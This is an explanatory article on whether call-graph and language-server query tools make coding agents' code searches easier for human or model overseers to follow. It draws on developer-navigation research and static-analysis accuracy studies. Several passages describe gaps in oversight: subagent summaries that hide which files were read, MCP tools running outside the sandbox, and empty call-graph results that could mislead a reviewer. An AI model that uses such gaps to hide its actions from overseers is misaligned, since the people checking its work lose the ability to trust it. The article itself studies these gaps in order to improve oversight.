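# Do structured query tools make coding agents' exploration of code easier to oversee?

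## How coding agents search code and what their overseers can see

A coding agent is a program that lets a large language model work on a software project. The model reads files, runs commands, edits code and tests the result, often for many steps without human intervention. Before it can change anything, it has to find the right place in the code, which researchers call localization. Most agents do this by searching files for words, much as a programmer would at a command line. Some also have tools that run predefined queries about the code's structure, such as finding which functions call a given function or which files depend on a given module.

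The choice of search tool matters to an agent's overseer as well as its user. An overseer is a person or monitoring model that watches an agent's run or judges its result, using a record to work out what the agent looked for, what it found and why it looked where it did. Legibility is how well the record lets the overseer do this. Whether structured tools improve legibility is an open question. Most of the evidence is indirect, because studies have mainly scored agents on success and cost, and seldom on whether anyone could follow what they did.

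### The agent loop

The software around the model, called the harness, gives the model its tools, runs its tool calls and keeps the record. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how this works in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The harness sends the model a prompt containing the user's request, instructions and a list of tools. The model replies with either a final message or a request for a tool call, such as running `ls`. If it requests a call, the harness runs it, appends the output to the prompt and queries the model again. This repeats until the model replies without requesting a tool call.

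*Understanding the Architecture of Coding Agents* (Valente, 2026) presents Ark, a research agent whose whole loop takes just 18 lines of Python. Its model can list files, read a file, find text, run the tests or finish. A language model retains nothing between requests, so the harness has to resend the history each time. Ark sends a summary of the files read and the searches made, plus the four most recent steps in detail. Each new call therefore depends on what earlier calls returned, so a search tool affects both what information the model has and where it looks next.

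Anthropic describes an example run in the documentation for its coding agent, Claude Code. A user asks the agent to fix the failing tests in `auth.ts`. The agent runs the tests and gets three failures, reads `auth.ts` and its test file, edits the code, reruns the tests, and reports that all three pass. During the run, the harness emits one message for each tool call and another for each result. Software built on the harness can process every message or only the final one, which contains the answer and the cost, so two overseers of the same run may see very different amounts of it.

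A trajectory is the full, ordered record of an agent's run. In Codex, a typical step produces one entry with the tool's name (`shell`) and arguments (`cat README.md`), then another with the output. The model's reasoning appears beside them only as a short summary and an encrypted block, so the record shows what the agent did more fully than why it did it.

### Text search and structured queries

Text search means matching words or patterns in files, typically with the command-line programs grep or ripgrep. The output is a list of matching lines with their file names, and the agent opens whichever files look promising. In *Inside the Scaffold*, Rombaut (2026) read the source code of 13 open-source coding agents and found that eight work this way. In these eight, the harness runs the search commands, while the model writes the queries, interprets the matches and decides where to look next.

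In the other agents in Rombaut's sample, the harness does more of the work. Aider builds a graph of references between files and ranks the files with PageRank, Google's algorithm for ranking web pages. Prometheus loads the parsed code into a graph database and gives the model ten tools for moving through it. Claude Code is not in the sample because Anthropic does not publish its source code, but it works like the majority, according to Anthropic's tool documentation. On macOS and Linux, it searches with `find` and `grep` in the shell by default, and its tool for structural navigation works only after the user installs a plugin.

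Text search can answer a structural question if the pattern is good enough. Zed, which makes a code editor with a built-in agent, suggests in its documentation that an agent about to rename the function `parse_config` should search for `parse_config\(` to find the calls to it. The opening parenthesis filters out most comments and variable names that contain the function's name.

A structured query tool lets an agent state its question directly, by naming a function and a relation, and returns the functions or files that have that relation to it. Sepidband, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *How Should Agents See Code?*, set out the main relations as separate maps of a codebase. A syntax tree records which files and classes contain which definitions. A call graph links each function to the functions it calls, even when they are in distant files. An import graph links each file to the files it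 imports. Sepidband and colleagues gave Claude Code a set of tools for each map, with names such as `callers_of`, `call_path` and `module_deps`.

Programmers have had queries like these for years, such as the "find references" command in their editors. Editors usually run them through the Language Server Protocol, which Microsoft introduced so that one program with knowledge of a language, called a language server, could serve many editors (*SWE-Master*, 2026). The editor sends a request, and the language server looks up the answer in an index that it updates as files change. In an example from *On Accelerating Grounded Code Development for Research* (2026), grep returns every textual match for a function named `getUser`, while `find_references` returns only the valid references. The paper recommends language-server queries for finding definitions and references, and grep for broad pattern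 matching. Several projects now give agents these functions. One of them, Serena, offers `find_symbol` and `find_referencing_symbols` for more than 40 programming languages, according to *Does a Language Server Save Tokens for Coding Agents?* (2026).

Many such tools reach the agent through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting models to outside software. An MCP server supplies a list of tools, which the model can use alongside the harness's built-in tools. MCP covers only the connection, so the server may wrap a language server or query a code index, a prebuilt store of a project's symbols and relations.

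Coding agents that have a structured query tool may rarely use it for structural questions. In *Analyzing and Mitigating Cost-Inefficient Behaviors in Coding Agents*, Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) gave two agents a popular code index named CodeGraph and instructed them to prefer it to grep for finding symbols and tracing calls. The agents queried it in 74% to 97.5% of tasks, depending on the agent, model and benchmark, but mostly to fetch a function's source or find where it was. Questions about callers, callees or the impact of a change made up at most 1.6% of Claude Code's queries and between 3% and 7% of those from the bare-bones Mini-SWE-Agent. *How Much Static Structure Do Code Agents Need?* (2026) offered a call-graph tool as an option in a 20-task pilot, and the agent typically went on using plain grep. So a result for "agents with a structured tool" may mostly reflect a different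 way of fetching source code, and it provides little evidence about caller queries unless the study counts them.

### Building a call graph

A tool usually computes the call graph from the source text, without running the program. *Codebase-Memory* (Vogel, Meyer-Eschenbach and colleagues, 2026) describes how its own index is built. A parser first turns each file into a syntax tree. The indexer then walks the trees, registers every function and class under its full name, and records every import and the location of every call.

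Linking is the hard part, because a call site contains only a short name. Suppose a file imports the module `payment` from the folder `billing` and then calls `payment.charge(...)`. The indexer looks up `payment` in that file's imports, gets `billing.payment`, adds `charge`, and finds `billing.payment.charge` in the register. It then stores an arrow from the calling function to that one. Vogel and colleagues assign this kind of match a confidence of 0.95. If the imports give no match, the indexer tries the calling file's own module (0.90), later a name with only one definition in the whole project (0.75), and as a last resort a similarly spelled name (0.30 to 0.40). They observe that imports and same-module matches resolve about 80% of calls in well-organized code.

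Once the arrows exist, a tool can find the callers of `charge()` by looking up the arrows that point to it. The quality of the answer depends on the programming language and the method used to draw the arrows. Python programs often pass functions around in variables, so *PyCG* (2021) first records which names the program assigns to which others. Sepidband and colleagues resolved Python calls with an analysis library for that language, but for C and C++ they matched calls to definitions by name. Every method misses some calls. A guessed arrow also looks like any other in the agent's log unless the tool returns its confidence score.

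### One bug, two logs

In an invented example, a shop's software has a function `charge()` in `billing/payment.py` that takes money from a customer's card. The function returns normally even when the bank declines the card. A user asks an agent to make it raise an error instead. The agent needs to know which other functions call `charge()`, because each will have to handle the error.

In one run the agent has only text search. It searches for "charge" and gets 40 lines: the definition, three real calls, 14 comments, 21 lines with longer names such as `surcharge` and `charge_id`, and a call to `battery.charge()` in code for the shop's handheld scanners, which is unrelated to payment. In the other run the agent asks a structured tool for the function's callers and gets three functions in three other files.

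| Step | Log with text search | Log with a caller query |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Read `billing/payment.py` | Read `billing/payment.py` |
| 2 | `grep -rn "charge" .` returns 40 lines from 16 files | `callers_of("billing.payment.charge")` returns `complete_order` in `shop/checkout.py`, `renew` in `subscriptions/renewal.py` and `settle` in `invoices/settle.py` |
| 3 | Open `devices/power.py` (the battery code) | Open `shop/checkout.py` |
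| 4 | Open `shop/checkout.py` | Open `subscriptions/renewal.py` |
| 5 | Open `subscriptions/renewal.py` | Open `invoices/settle.py` |
| 6 | Open `invoices/settle.py` | Edit `charge()` |
| 7 | Edit `charge()` | |

With the caller query, every file the agent opens after step 2 is listed in the query's results. An overseer can see what the agent wanted to know and check that it looked at all three callers. With text search, the overseer has to guess why an agent working on a payment bug is reading battery code, and the explanation is one line among 40. The overseer also has to sort those lines to find out whether the agent skipped a caller.

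The example overstates the advantage of the caller query, though. Zed's technique of including the parenthesis in the search would have removed most of the noise, leaving the definition, the three calls and `battery.charge()`, which a pattern for `charge(` alone can't distinguish from a call to the right function. Anyone can reproduce the 40 lines of raw matches by running the same command, but the three functions come from an analysis that the overseer has to trust or repeat.

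### Five parts of legibility

"Easier to oversee" covers several different properties, and a tool can improve some of them while leaving others alone or making them worse.

Length and cost are the simplest to measure. They cover the number of calls the agent makes, the amount of text it reads, and the money and time the run takes. A shorter log is less work to read. Predictability is how similar repeated runs are. If the agent attempts the `charge()` fix ten times, it may open much the same files each time or different ones, and an overseer who knows the usual path can spot a departure from it. The audit trail is complete if someone can establish afterwards what the agent read, ran and changed.

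Scope adherence means keeping to the reads, edits and commands that the user's task authorizes. Opening `devices/power.py` was harmless, but the same habit might do harm in a project that holds customer records or passwords. It is also debatable whether a request to fix `charge()` covers edits to the three callers. The last consideration is value to a reviewer, who has to decide whether to accept the change and wants to know if the agent checked everything the change could break.

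In one of Valente's test tasks, Ark, which has only text search, had to rename a public function and update its uses. It finished in nine tool calls and 23 seconds, and all the tests it could see passed. But it had missed some uses, and one module still depended on the old name, so the hidden tests crashed on an import error. Ark keeps a plain-text trace of its exchanges with the model. A reviewer who relied on this brief log and the passing tests would still have accepted a broken change. This was a single run of a small agent, so it doesn't show how often such failures happen.

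A log can also be short because another agent did the work. Claude Code can hand a search to a subagent, a second agent with its own conversation, and the parent conversation receives only the subagent's final result. An overseer who reads only the parent conversation sees one call and a summary, and cannot tell which files the summary is based on.

Predictability has a similar weakness, because if the call graph is missing a call, a caller query will omit the same function every time. A caller query run through an MCP server could also leave a clearer log entry than grep but run under weaker restrictions. Bolin notes that Codex's sandbox, which limits what commands can touch, applies only to Codex's own shell tool, and that tools from MCP servers have to enforce their own limits.

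There are three main views of what this means for oversight. The first is that structured queries make an agent's exploration easier to follow, check and limit. The second is that text search is already good enough for both agents and overseers. The third is that the search tool matters less than what the harness records and permits.

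## Why structured queries should help, according to studies of how developers navigate

The best argument that structured queries should help comes from research on human programmers. They also have to find their way through unfamiliar code, and according to *Find Unique Usages* (2020) they spend 35% to 50% of their development time navigating it. Researchers have watched programmers navigate, logged their clicks and asked them to think aloud. Many of these researchers use a theory that gives a large role to the links between pieces of code. If the theory also holds for agents, an agent with better links should wander less and leave a log that is easier for an overseer to understand.

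### Information foraging theory

Pirolli and Card (1995), in *Information Foraging in Information Access Environments*, based information foraging theory on optimal foraging theory, which biologists use to explain animals' feeding habits as ways of getting the most energy for the time spent hunting and eating. They argued that people looking for information face a similar trade-off, and applied the idea to a program for browsing about a million documents. Pirolli and Card (1999), in *Information foraging*, developed it into models of how long to stay in one place, how to judge a source from the outside and which items are worth pursuing.

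Lawrance, Bogart and colleagues (2013), in *How Programmers Debug, Revisited*, adapted the vocabulary of information foraging theory to code. The prey is whatever the programmer needs to know to fix the bug. Patches are places that may contain it, such as a file, a class or a list of search results. Links lead from one patch to another, and following one takes some effort, which may be a single click. Cues are the words and other signs near a link that hint at what is on the other side. Information scent is the searcher's own estimate, based on those cues, of what following the link will yield and how much effort it will take. An overseer can see the cues on the screen but has to infer the scent from them.

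In the `charge()` example, the prey is the set of functions that will break once `charge()` starts raising an error, and the patches are the shop's files. The call to `battery.charge()` has a strong scent because it contains the main word in the user's request, but it is irrelevant, and a caller query leaves it out. The agent still has to judge `complete_order` and `renew` partly by their names. *Faster but Not Wiser* (2025), a study of programmers using GitHub Copilot, lists call relationships alongside identifiers and file names as the scents that programmers follow.

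According to *A theory of how developers seek information* (Henley, 2021), a searcher always has three options: keep reading the current patch, follow a link to another, or change the environment to make the search easier, which is called enrichment. The theory predicts that the searcher will choose the option with the highest expected value per unit of expected effort. Running a text search is a form of enrichment because it creates a new patch, the list of results. By the same logic, so is running a caller query. The two lists differ in how many entries are worth following and how easily the searcher can tell which ones are.

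### When to leave a file

The theory's central quantity is the rate of gain, R. Bryant (2014), in *Information foraging theory*, sets out Pirolli and Card's formula for it:

R = G / (T_between + T_within)

G is the total value of the information gained. T_between is the time the searcher spends looking for patches and moving to them, and T_within is the time spent reading inside them. A good searcher maximizes R.

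Reading a file usually brings diminishing returns, so at some point it is better to move on. According to the biologist Eric Charnov's marginal value theorem, the best time to leave is when the current rate of gain drops to the best achievable average for the whole search. *MVT Explorer* (Pavlic, 2026) gives this average as R* = g(h*) / (s + h*), where s is the average search time between patches (here, files), h* is the best time to stay in a patch, and g(h*) is the value collected in that time.

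Suppose every relevant file yields 9 points of value in the first minute of reading, 4 in the second, 2 in the third and 1 in the fourth. Getting from one relevant file to the next takes a programmer six minutes with text search, including time lost on files like the battery code, and one minute with a caller query.

| Minutes spent in each file | Points gained per file | Points per minute with text search | Points per minute with a caller query |
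|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 1.29 | 4.50 |
| 2 | 13 | 1.63 | 4.33 |
| 3 | 15 | 1.67 | 3.75 |
| 4 | 16 | 1.60 | 3.20 |

With text search, the programmer does best by staying three minutes. The third minute brings 2 points, more than the average of 1.67 per minute, but the fourth brings only 1. With the caller query, the programmer should leave after one minute, because a second minute would bring 4 points and moving on brings 4.5 per minute. Wolfe (2025), in *The marginal value theorem (usually) tells you when it is time*, reports that people in simple laboratory tasks also tend to stay longer in a patch when the trip to the next one takes longer.

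An overseer may not welcome the change, because the programmer with the caller query gains value almost three times as fast but leaves 7 of the 16 points in each file uncollected. The calculation also assumes that there is always another file as good as the last, but `charge()` has only three callers, and a correct fix requires the agent to understand all of them. A reviewer of that fix cares whether the agent covered all three, which R doesn't measure. So the formula gives a good reason to expect faster searches, but a weaker reason to expect thorough searches.

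A searcher can use the same reasoning to decide which files to skip. Bryant repeats an example from Pirolli about a woman who runs a small business by email. Each order earns her $10, each spam message saves her an average of 10 cents, and either takes a minute to read. If she gets one order every four hours, reading only orders earns her about 4 cents a minute, which is less than she gets from reading spam, so spam is worth reading. If she gets one every hour, orders alone earn her about 16 cents a minute, and she should ignore the spam, however much of it arrives. Similarly, a caller query lets a programmer reach the good files quickly, so a doubtful one like `devices/power.py` is no longer worth opening.

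These calculations describe an ideal searcher. Pirolli and Card cautioned in 1995 that people often settle for a choice that is good enough, with limited information and time to think.

### Predicting where programmers go

Lawrance and colleagues tested whether scent and links could predict how programmers move through code. They recruited 12 professional programmers from IBM and had usable data from ten. Participants spent up to an hour on each of two open bug reports for RSSOwl, a news reader with about 80,000 lines of Java. One report was about a broken feature and the other was about a missing feature. Participants thought aloud as they worked in Eclipse, a programming environment that lets users click on a method call to open the method's definition.

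Participants talked about scent roughly four times as often as about hypotheses about where the bug was or how to fix it. This was true of every participant on both bugs. The researchers concede that scent may be easier to put into words because it relates to something visible on the screen.

They then ran a model called PFIS (Programmer Flow by Information Scent). It maps every link a programmer could follow in the code and scores each one by how closely the words around it match the bug report. It then simulates many programmers spreading out from the starting point, with more of them taking the higher-scoring links, and predicts that real programmers will go where most of the simulated ones end up.

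The researchers compared PFIS with a simpler method that ignored links and ranked code by its similarity to the bug report. PFIS ranked the programmer's actual next stop about 22 places higher on average for the broken feature, but about 15 places lower for the missing feature. Lawrance and colleagues suspect that the two kinds of report call for different models. Two bugs are too few to tell, but existing links could plausibly be a poor guide when a feature is missing.

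Later versions of the model also combine links and words. *PFIS-V* (Srinivasa Ragavan, Pandya and colleagues, 2017) illustrates this with three short functions, in which `average` calls both `sum` and `count`. A programmer reading `count` can scroll to either of the others. The model rates `average` as the more likely choice because it calls `count` and shares more words with it. *Reactive information foraging for evolving goals* (2010) tested an earlier version that allowed for goals that change during the work. It used seven months of programmers' daily navigation and reported that the model predicted it remarkably well.

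These models are relevant to oversight because they can predict a programmer's moves without information about what the programmer is thinking. In Lawrance and colleagues' study, the text of the bug report predicted the programmer's next stop better than the programmer's own remarks did, by about 50 places in the ranking. Part of the reason is that a program compared the remarks with the code word by word, and many were as vague as "Where is that?" Still, the result suggests that someone with the task description and a map of the code can anticipate a fair number of a searcher's moves without any explanation.

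The study is weaker as evidence against text search. The simpler method was a formula for ranking code, and the study did not compare programmers who had structural links with programmers who had only search. Few participants made progress with Eclipse's search feature, which listed results alphabetically. A current model using grep is a stronger alternative to structural links than that feature was.

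### Misjudged links and different aims

In *Foraging and navigations, fundamentally*, Piorkowski, Henley and colleagues (2016) found that more than half of developers' navigation choices produced less value than the developers had predicted, and nearly 40% took more effort than predicted.

Structured queries should help with the first problem more than the second. If the call graph is right, a developer who opens a function from a list of callers knows that it makes the call, but the list doesn't show how long the function will take to understand. *Find Unique Usages* notes that developers still find navigation difficult even though many tools already let them follow relations between pieces of code.

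*The whats and hows of programmers' foraging diets* (Piorkowski, Fleming and colleagues, 2013) analyzed nine professional developers as they debugged. The developers spent half their time foraging, and they relied on enrichment, which includes creating new lists and views, more than the researchers had expected. That is encouraging for query tools of either kind, since a query produces a new list.

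Developers with different goals take different routes through code, even when the bug is the same. In *To Fix or to Learn?*, Piorkowski, Fleming and colleagues (2015) gave 11 computer science students a bug in jEdit, a text editor with almost 100,000 lines of Java. Six had to fix the bug, and the other five had to learn enough to help a new colleague fix it. Each had 30 minutes and the same tools, including Eclipse. The researchers identified 81 moments when a participant chose between places to go next, then classified the participant's goal using Sillito and colleagues' earlier list of 44 questions that developers ask.

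The two groups differed significantly in where they chose their next step from, but not in their goals. The students who were there to learn chose more often from views that resembled a table of contents, such as the list of packages or a page of search results. So a list of text matches can also give an overview of a codebase. To recognize an unusual path, an overseer would need to know the searcher's task as well as its tools.

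In the same paper, Piorkowski and colleagues cite a study suggesting that methodical exploration before a change can halve the time spent on coding, and another that found developers avoid having to understand existing code whenever they can. Together, these findings make a decent case for structured tools, because a list of callers works as a checklist and makes methodical exploration easy enough that a hurried searcher might do it.

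### Three predictions for agents

Agents with structured queries should make fewer wasted visits to files that contribute nothing to the task. This follows from both the formula and the finding that developers overrate many links. It should hold best for functions like `charge()`, which have only a few callers. A project's logging function may have hundreds, so the list is as long as grep's output and the agent must again judge entries by their names. A low count of wasted visits can also mislead, because a caller missing from the call graph makes the agent's exploration look more efficient in the log.

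Agents with structured queries should also take more similar paths when they repeat a task. To search text, an agent has to make up a pattern, and it might try `charge`, `charge(` or "declined" on different runs. Each pattern returns different lines and so gives the agent different cues for the next step. There is essentially only one way to ask for the callers of `charge()`, and every run that does so starts from the same three functions. A harness can also provide some of this consistency by fixing the order of the search, whatever tool finds the code. Rombaut describes how Agentless, one of the agents in the sample, narrows its search from files to classes to lines in successive model calls, each of which sees only what the previous stage selected.

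The third prediction, that an observer should be able to infer the purpose of more of the agent's steps, matters most to an overseer. PFIS could predict where programmers would go on the broken-feature task because the model had the same links and cues they did. A caller query puts similar information in the log. In the `charge()` example, the log shows the question the agent asked and the functions it could open next.

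An observer may still not be able to infer much. In an example from Lawrance and colleagues, if a programmer could go to any of 1,000 places, PFIS would need to list 200 of them to have a 90% chance of including the one the programmer chose. Their participants also often set out to find one thing, noticed something more interesting and followed that instead, often without saying that they had given up on the original search. If an agent did the same, its log would show every link it followed but not its overall plan.

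### How far the comparison with developers holds

The main resource agents use to get information is tokens, the small units of text that models process. *JET* (2026), a paper on agents that answer questions about codebases, describes the basic constraint, which is that the codebase is much larger than the model's context window, the text it can take in at one time. A programmer who opens the battery code by mistake can close it and forget about it. When an agent opens it, the file usually stays in the context, and the model has to process it again at each later step unless the harness removes it. Opening an irrelevant file may therefore be worse for an agent than for a person, which strengthens the case for structured queries.

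The rule for leaving a file applies less well to agents, because an agent asks for a whole file or a range of lines and so has to decide how much to read before it has seen any of it. Agents still have a reason to read less. Vogel and colleagues cite a benchmark in which exploring thoroughly conflicted with saving tokens. But a harness can help an agent choose what to read without a call graph. *FastCode* (2026) has its agent look at file paths, match counts and the signatures of classes and functions before it reads full code. One of its two exploration tools is a pattern search that returns the number of matches in each file, which gives text search a better scent.

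The formula also assumes that searching and reading alternate, but agents can do both at once. *CodeScout* (2026) lets its search agent run up to five shell commands in parallel per turn, with four or six turns depending on the model, so even a very short search can include 20 or 30 commands. The agent could open all three callers of `charge()` together, along with the battery code. The wrong choice would then use tokens but add hardly any time. It would also be harder to interpret, because the agent chose all four files before seeing what was in any of them, and a reader can't tell from their order in the log which one it thought most promising.

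An agent may not need cues if it remembers the code. *Schrödinger's Code Repository* (2026) tested models on SWE-bench, a set of real bug reports from public Python projects, after altering the projects so that they looked unfamiliar. Performance fell by 6.0% to 14.4%, and the agents explored more before attempting a fix. On a well-known project, an agent may go straight to the right file because it saw that project in training. This is efficient, but the log doesn't show why the agent chose that file, and a structured query tool can't add a reason if the agent never ran a search. The theory should apply better to private code, where the agent has to rely on cues in the code itself.

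Hu and colleagues found that agents given a code index seldom asked about callers, which is a problem for all three predictions because they assume that the agent uses the structural queries it has. *RepoNav* (2026) reports a related problem across seven models: agents often reached a relevant file but failed to pick out the right function. Showing them more of the file's structure wasn't enough to fix this. Reorganizing the search results around files, in a form the agent could navigate, helped even with the same search method. This fits the theory's emphasis on how an environment presents its links, but it also means that adding a call graph may achieve little if the tool presents the answers badly.

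Some work on agents already draws on foraging theory. *GraphScent* (2026), a method for localization when the model can read only a limited amount of code, cites research on information foraging and refers to scent in its name. It aims to help the agent find code, just as the developer studies set out to explain how people find it. None of the developer studies measured whether an onlooker understood the search. *To Fix or to Learn?* came close, because half of its participants were preparing to help a colleague, but the researchers studied how they searched and didn't bring in a colleague to see what they had learned.

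The methods of these studies give some idea of how hard it is to follow a search from outside. Lawrance and colleagues found that transcripts of what people said left out much of what they did, such as hovering over a method to read its documentation, which the researchers caught only by watching the videos. An agent's harness avoids that problem by logging every tool call. Reasons were harder to recover than actions. In the fix-or-learn study, Piorkowski and colleagues had video of each participant, a screen recording and a running commentary, but still went back over the session with each participant to check where the decisions had been. Participants sometimes said that a decision the researchers had marked never happened, or pointed out one they had missed.

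## Why text search may be enough

The foraging argument for structured queries assumes that the links between pieces of code are accurate. Text search doesn't need that assumption, because a match shows only that a line contains a pattern. An empty result is also easy for an overseer to interpret, since it means that no searched line contains the pattern. Text search also covers material that call graphs leave out. Agents that rely on it have performed very well.

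### What text search can reach

According to *How Much Static Structure Do Code Agents Need?*, text search appeals to builders of agents because it is fast, works in any programming language, tolerates broken code and needs no elaborate index. Agents often leave code broken partway through a change, and grep can still search a file when a missing bracket might make a parser fail.

Call-graph tools are more likely to fail on a project. *PyCG* reports that its tool produced call graphs for only 106 of 570 projects that used a particular library, because the rest were in Python 2, an older version of the language. *DyPyBench* (2024), a collection of 50 runnable Python projects, reports that PyCG failed on 11 of them. Six took more than six hours, three needed more than 60 GB of memory and two crashed the tool.

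A call graph also leaves out anything that isn't a function. Suppose the shop in the `charge()` example has a settings file with the line `on_renewal: charge`, and a help page about charges to declined cards. Both may need to change once `charge()` raises an error, and a text search for "charge" finds both.

An index can also go out of date, and an agent makes this more likely by editing the code as it works. If the agent adds a fourth caller of `charge()` and then queries an index built before the edit, the result lists only three callers. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Effective and Efficient Context Retrieval via Partial Dependency Graph*, also object to the time it takes to build a graph of a whole project. One tool needed more than four minutes for one project, and they cite estimates of several hours for codebases above 100,000 lines. Simpler graphs are much faster to build. *How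 Much Static Structure Do Code Agents Need?* reports build times of 7 seconds for a project with 73,000 lines and 133 seconds for one with 367,000, and its indexer reprocesses only the affected files after a change. Build time is therefore a weak objection to a basic call graph, but the index still has to keep up with the agent's edits.

### How a call graph goes wrong

Static analysis, which doesn't run the program, struggles when the program chooses which function to call as it runs. In the shop's code, the choice might depend on the settings file:

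```python
action = settings["on_renewal"]      # "charge"
getattr(payment, action)(customer)
```

Here `getattr` looks up a function by its name, a technique called reflection. PyCG ignores the effects of `getattr`, so its list of callers would omit this one. A text search for "charge" finds the line in the settings file, although the agent still has to find the code that reads it. But a search for a function's full name misses the call if the program builds that name from pieces, such as `"process_" + kind`.

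Plugins and subcommands cause similar trouble. Asciinema, a program that records terminal sessions, chooses what to do roughly like this:

```python
parser.set_defaults(cmd=RecordCommand)
command = args.cmd(...)
command.execute()
```

The first line stores a class as a value, the second creates an object from whichever class is stored, and the third runs that object's `execute` method. Choosing which method to run based on the object is called dynamic dispatch. A reader can see that `RecordCommand` will run, but an analyzer has to track the class through the argument parser to connect the call to `RecordCommand`.

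JavaScript programs often select functions by property name. *Automatic Root Cause Quantification for Missing Edges in JavaScript Call Graphs* (2022) explains the difference between a name that is visible in the code and one that the program computes, as in these two calls:

```javascript
handlers.charge(order);
handlers[request.action](order);
```

An analysis can usually resolve a direct function call. A call that looks up its target in a table such as `handlers` may run any function in that table, so a tool has to guess which function is called or leave out the link between caller and function.

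A call graph can also contain false links:

```python
pay = charge
pay = simulate_charge
pay(order)
```

Only `simulate_charge` runs, but an analysis that ignores statement order links the call to both functions. *Scalable and Precise Application-Centered Call Graph Construction for Python* (2023), which introduces the tool JARVIS, gives this as the main reason PyCG is less precise than JARVIS.

### How much call graphs miss

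Precision is the share of a graph's links that are real, and recall is the share of real links that the graph contains. Both measurements vary widely with the tool and the standard of comparison. *NoCFG* (2021) presents a lightweight tool that did well on five Python projects. *Call Me Maybe* (Bhuiyan, Pellegrino and colleagues, 2025) cites much lower figures for JavaScript from earlier studies of WALA, a leading analysis tool.

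| Tool and language | Standard of comparison | Precision | Recall | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PyCG, Python | Hand-built graphs of five small packages | 99.2% | 69.9% | *PyCG* |
| PyCG, Python | Calls observed while running 39 projects' tests | Not reported | 49% | *DyPyBench* |
| NoCFG, Python | Calls observed while running five projects' tests | 89.7% | 89.0% | *NoCFG* |
| WALA, JavaScript | Earlier studies | 30% | 62% | Bhuiyan and colleagues |

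The 49% figure looks worse than it is. Of the called functions PyCG missed, 59% were built-in Python methods, such as the one that strips spaces from a string, and about 12% were mismatches in how the two tools wrote names. An agent fixing `charge()` doesn't need either. But PyCG's 99.2% precision doesn't hold everywhere. In one of the JARVIS paper's tests, which started from an application's own code, its precision fell to 19% and JARVIS's to 35%.

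Newer tools haven't clearly solved the problem. *CPyGraph* (2026) describes an analyzer that found all 1,020 expected facts in its developers' own benchmark. On PyCG's 112 tiny test programs, it only tied with PyCG, as each tool found every call in 103 programs. Despite that score, PyCG's recall on real packages was 69.9%, so good results on tiny programs are a poor guide to results on real ones.

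The gaps may seldom matter for fixing bugs. In *How Much Static Structure Do Code Agents Need?*, fewer than 3% of the functions that agents had to find explicitly used dynamic dispatch. This is less reassuring about those functions' callers, because an ordinary function such as `charge()` can still have a caller that reaches it through a settings file.

### When the answer is "no callers"

When a structured query returns an empty list of callers, the tool's analysis found none, but the function may still have callers. An overseer who sees `callers_of("billing.payment.charge")` followed by an empty list in an agent's log would naturally conclude that nothing calls the function, and might approve a change that deletes it.

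*When Static Reachability Says No* (Zięba-Kozarzewski and Grzegorzewski, 2026) tested a related kind of negative answer. Security teams use call graphs to decide whether a program can ever reach vulnerable code, and they may stop looking at a warning if the answer is no. The researchers took the answers from a call graph built by Joern, a code analysis tool, then ran two Python programs to see which functions executed.

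Joern's graph showed no route to 123 of asciinema's 134 functions, but 113 of those 123 ran. The project's own test script alone ran 86 of them. Five security warnings were in code that the graph marked as unreachable, and all five were in functions that ran. In Sublist3r, which finds a website's subdomains, 19 of 24 supposedly unreachable functions ran.

The researchers chose two programs where Joern disagreed with a hand-built call graph, so these rates are not typical of Python programs. A caller query should also be wrong less often than a reachability query, because it looks only one link up. In a reachability query, one missing link cuts off everything below it. Restoring four links in asciinema, including those for its subcommands, made 50 of the 113 functions reachable. An agent that asks for a whole path between two functions risks the same problem as the security teams.

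Checking one call graph against another may not help. In asciinema, the same 66 functions were unreachable in both the hand-built graph and Joern's, but 57 of them ran. Zięba-Kozarzewski and Grzegorzewski also tried replacing "not reachable" with "unknown" when there were signs of gaps near the function. This corrected 62 of the 113 wrong answers in asciinema and 15 of the 19 in Sublist3r, but none of the five security warnings. In several cases the missing link was too far from the function for a local check to detect.

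An empty grep result can mislead too, such as when the agent misspelled the name. But the log records the exact pattern and folder, so an overseer can see what the search ruled out and repeat it with a better pattern. The overseer can't judge an empty list of callers without knowing which kinds of call the analyzer misses, and a log entry like the one above doesn't include that.

### Why makers of agents chose text search

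Developers of two coding agents have explained why they prefer text search, but they were comparing it with similarity search. Boris Cherny, who created Claude Code, wrote on Hacker News that early versions used a local vector database, according to Vadim's blog. A vector database stores pieces of code as lists of numbers that represent their meaning, so a search can return relevant code that shares no words with the query. Anthropic's team soon found that letting the model search step by step, which Cherny called agentic search, worked better. *Claude Code Doesn't Index Your Codebase. Here's What It Does Instead*, another post on that blog, adds that Cherny considered this approach simpler and said it avoided security issues.

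Nik Pash of Cline, another coding agent, is blunter in jxnl.co's *Why I Stopped Using RAG for Coding Agents and You Should Too* (2025): "I'm just actively anti-RAG at Cline." RAG, or retrieval-augmented generation, fetches relevant text, usually with similarity search, and adds it to the model's prompt. The article argues that code is logical and structured, so agents should explore it directly. That is a good argument against similarity search but hardly one against caller queries, because following calls is a way of exploring code directly.

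Makers disagree even about similarity search. Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, indexes codebases for it, according to the conference organizer AI Engineer, which summarized a talk by an employee of Cursor's database supplier. The makers' statements show that text search is good enough to build a successful product on. They are weak evidence about call graphs, and none of the reasons the makers give concerns whether a person can follow the agent's search.

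### LocAgent against Codex

*How Much Static Structure Do Code Agents Need?* compares LocAgent, an agent built around a code graph, with Codex, which uses grep. Both tried to find the functions that needed to change in 274 tasks from SWE-bench Lite, a smaller version of SWE-bench. An agent succeeded on a task only if its top five guesses included every function that the real fix had changed.

Codex succeeded on 83.2% of tasks and LocAgent on 59.5%. Codex's top five files included the right one in 96.7% of tasks, compared with 86.1% for LocAgent. More than half of the gap in success rates therefore came from picking out functions, where a call graph should be most useful.

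Both agents in the study had the same model and limits, but they differed in much more than their search tools. LocAgent has just three tools, which search for code by keyword, follow links in the graph and fetch the code of a chosen item (Chen, Tang and colleagues, 2025). Codex has a shell, so its model can combine commands, search with any pattern and read any part of a file. The model was GPT-5.1-codex, which OpenAI built for Codex, whereas Chen and colleagues developed LocAgent with older models.

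LocAgent did much better in its developers' own tests on the same 274 tasks.

| Agent | Model | Found all functions in top five | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| LocAgent | Claude 3.5 | 73.4% | Chen and colleagues |
| OpenHands (no code graph) | Claude 3.5 | 68.3% | Chen and colleagues |
| SWE-agent (no code graph) | Claude 3.5 | 64.2% | Chen and colleagues |
| LocAgent | GPT-5.1-codex | 59.5% | *How Much Static Structure Do Code Agents Need?* |
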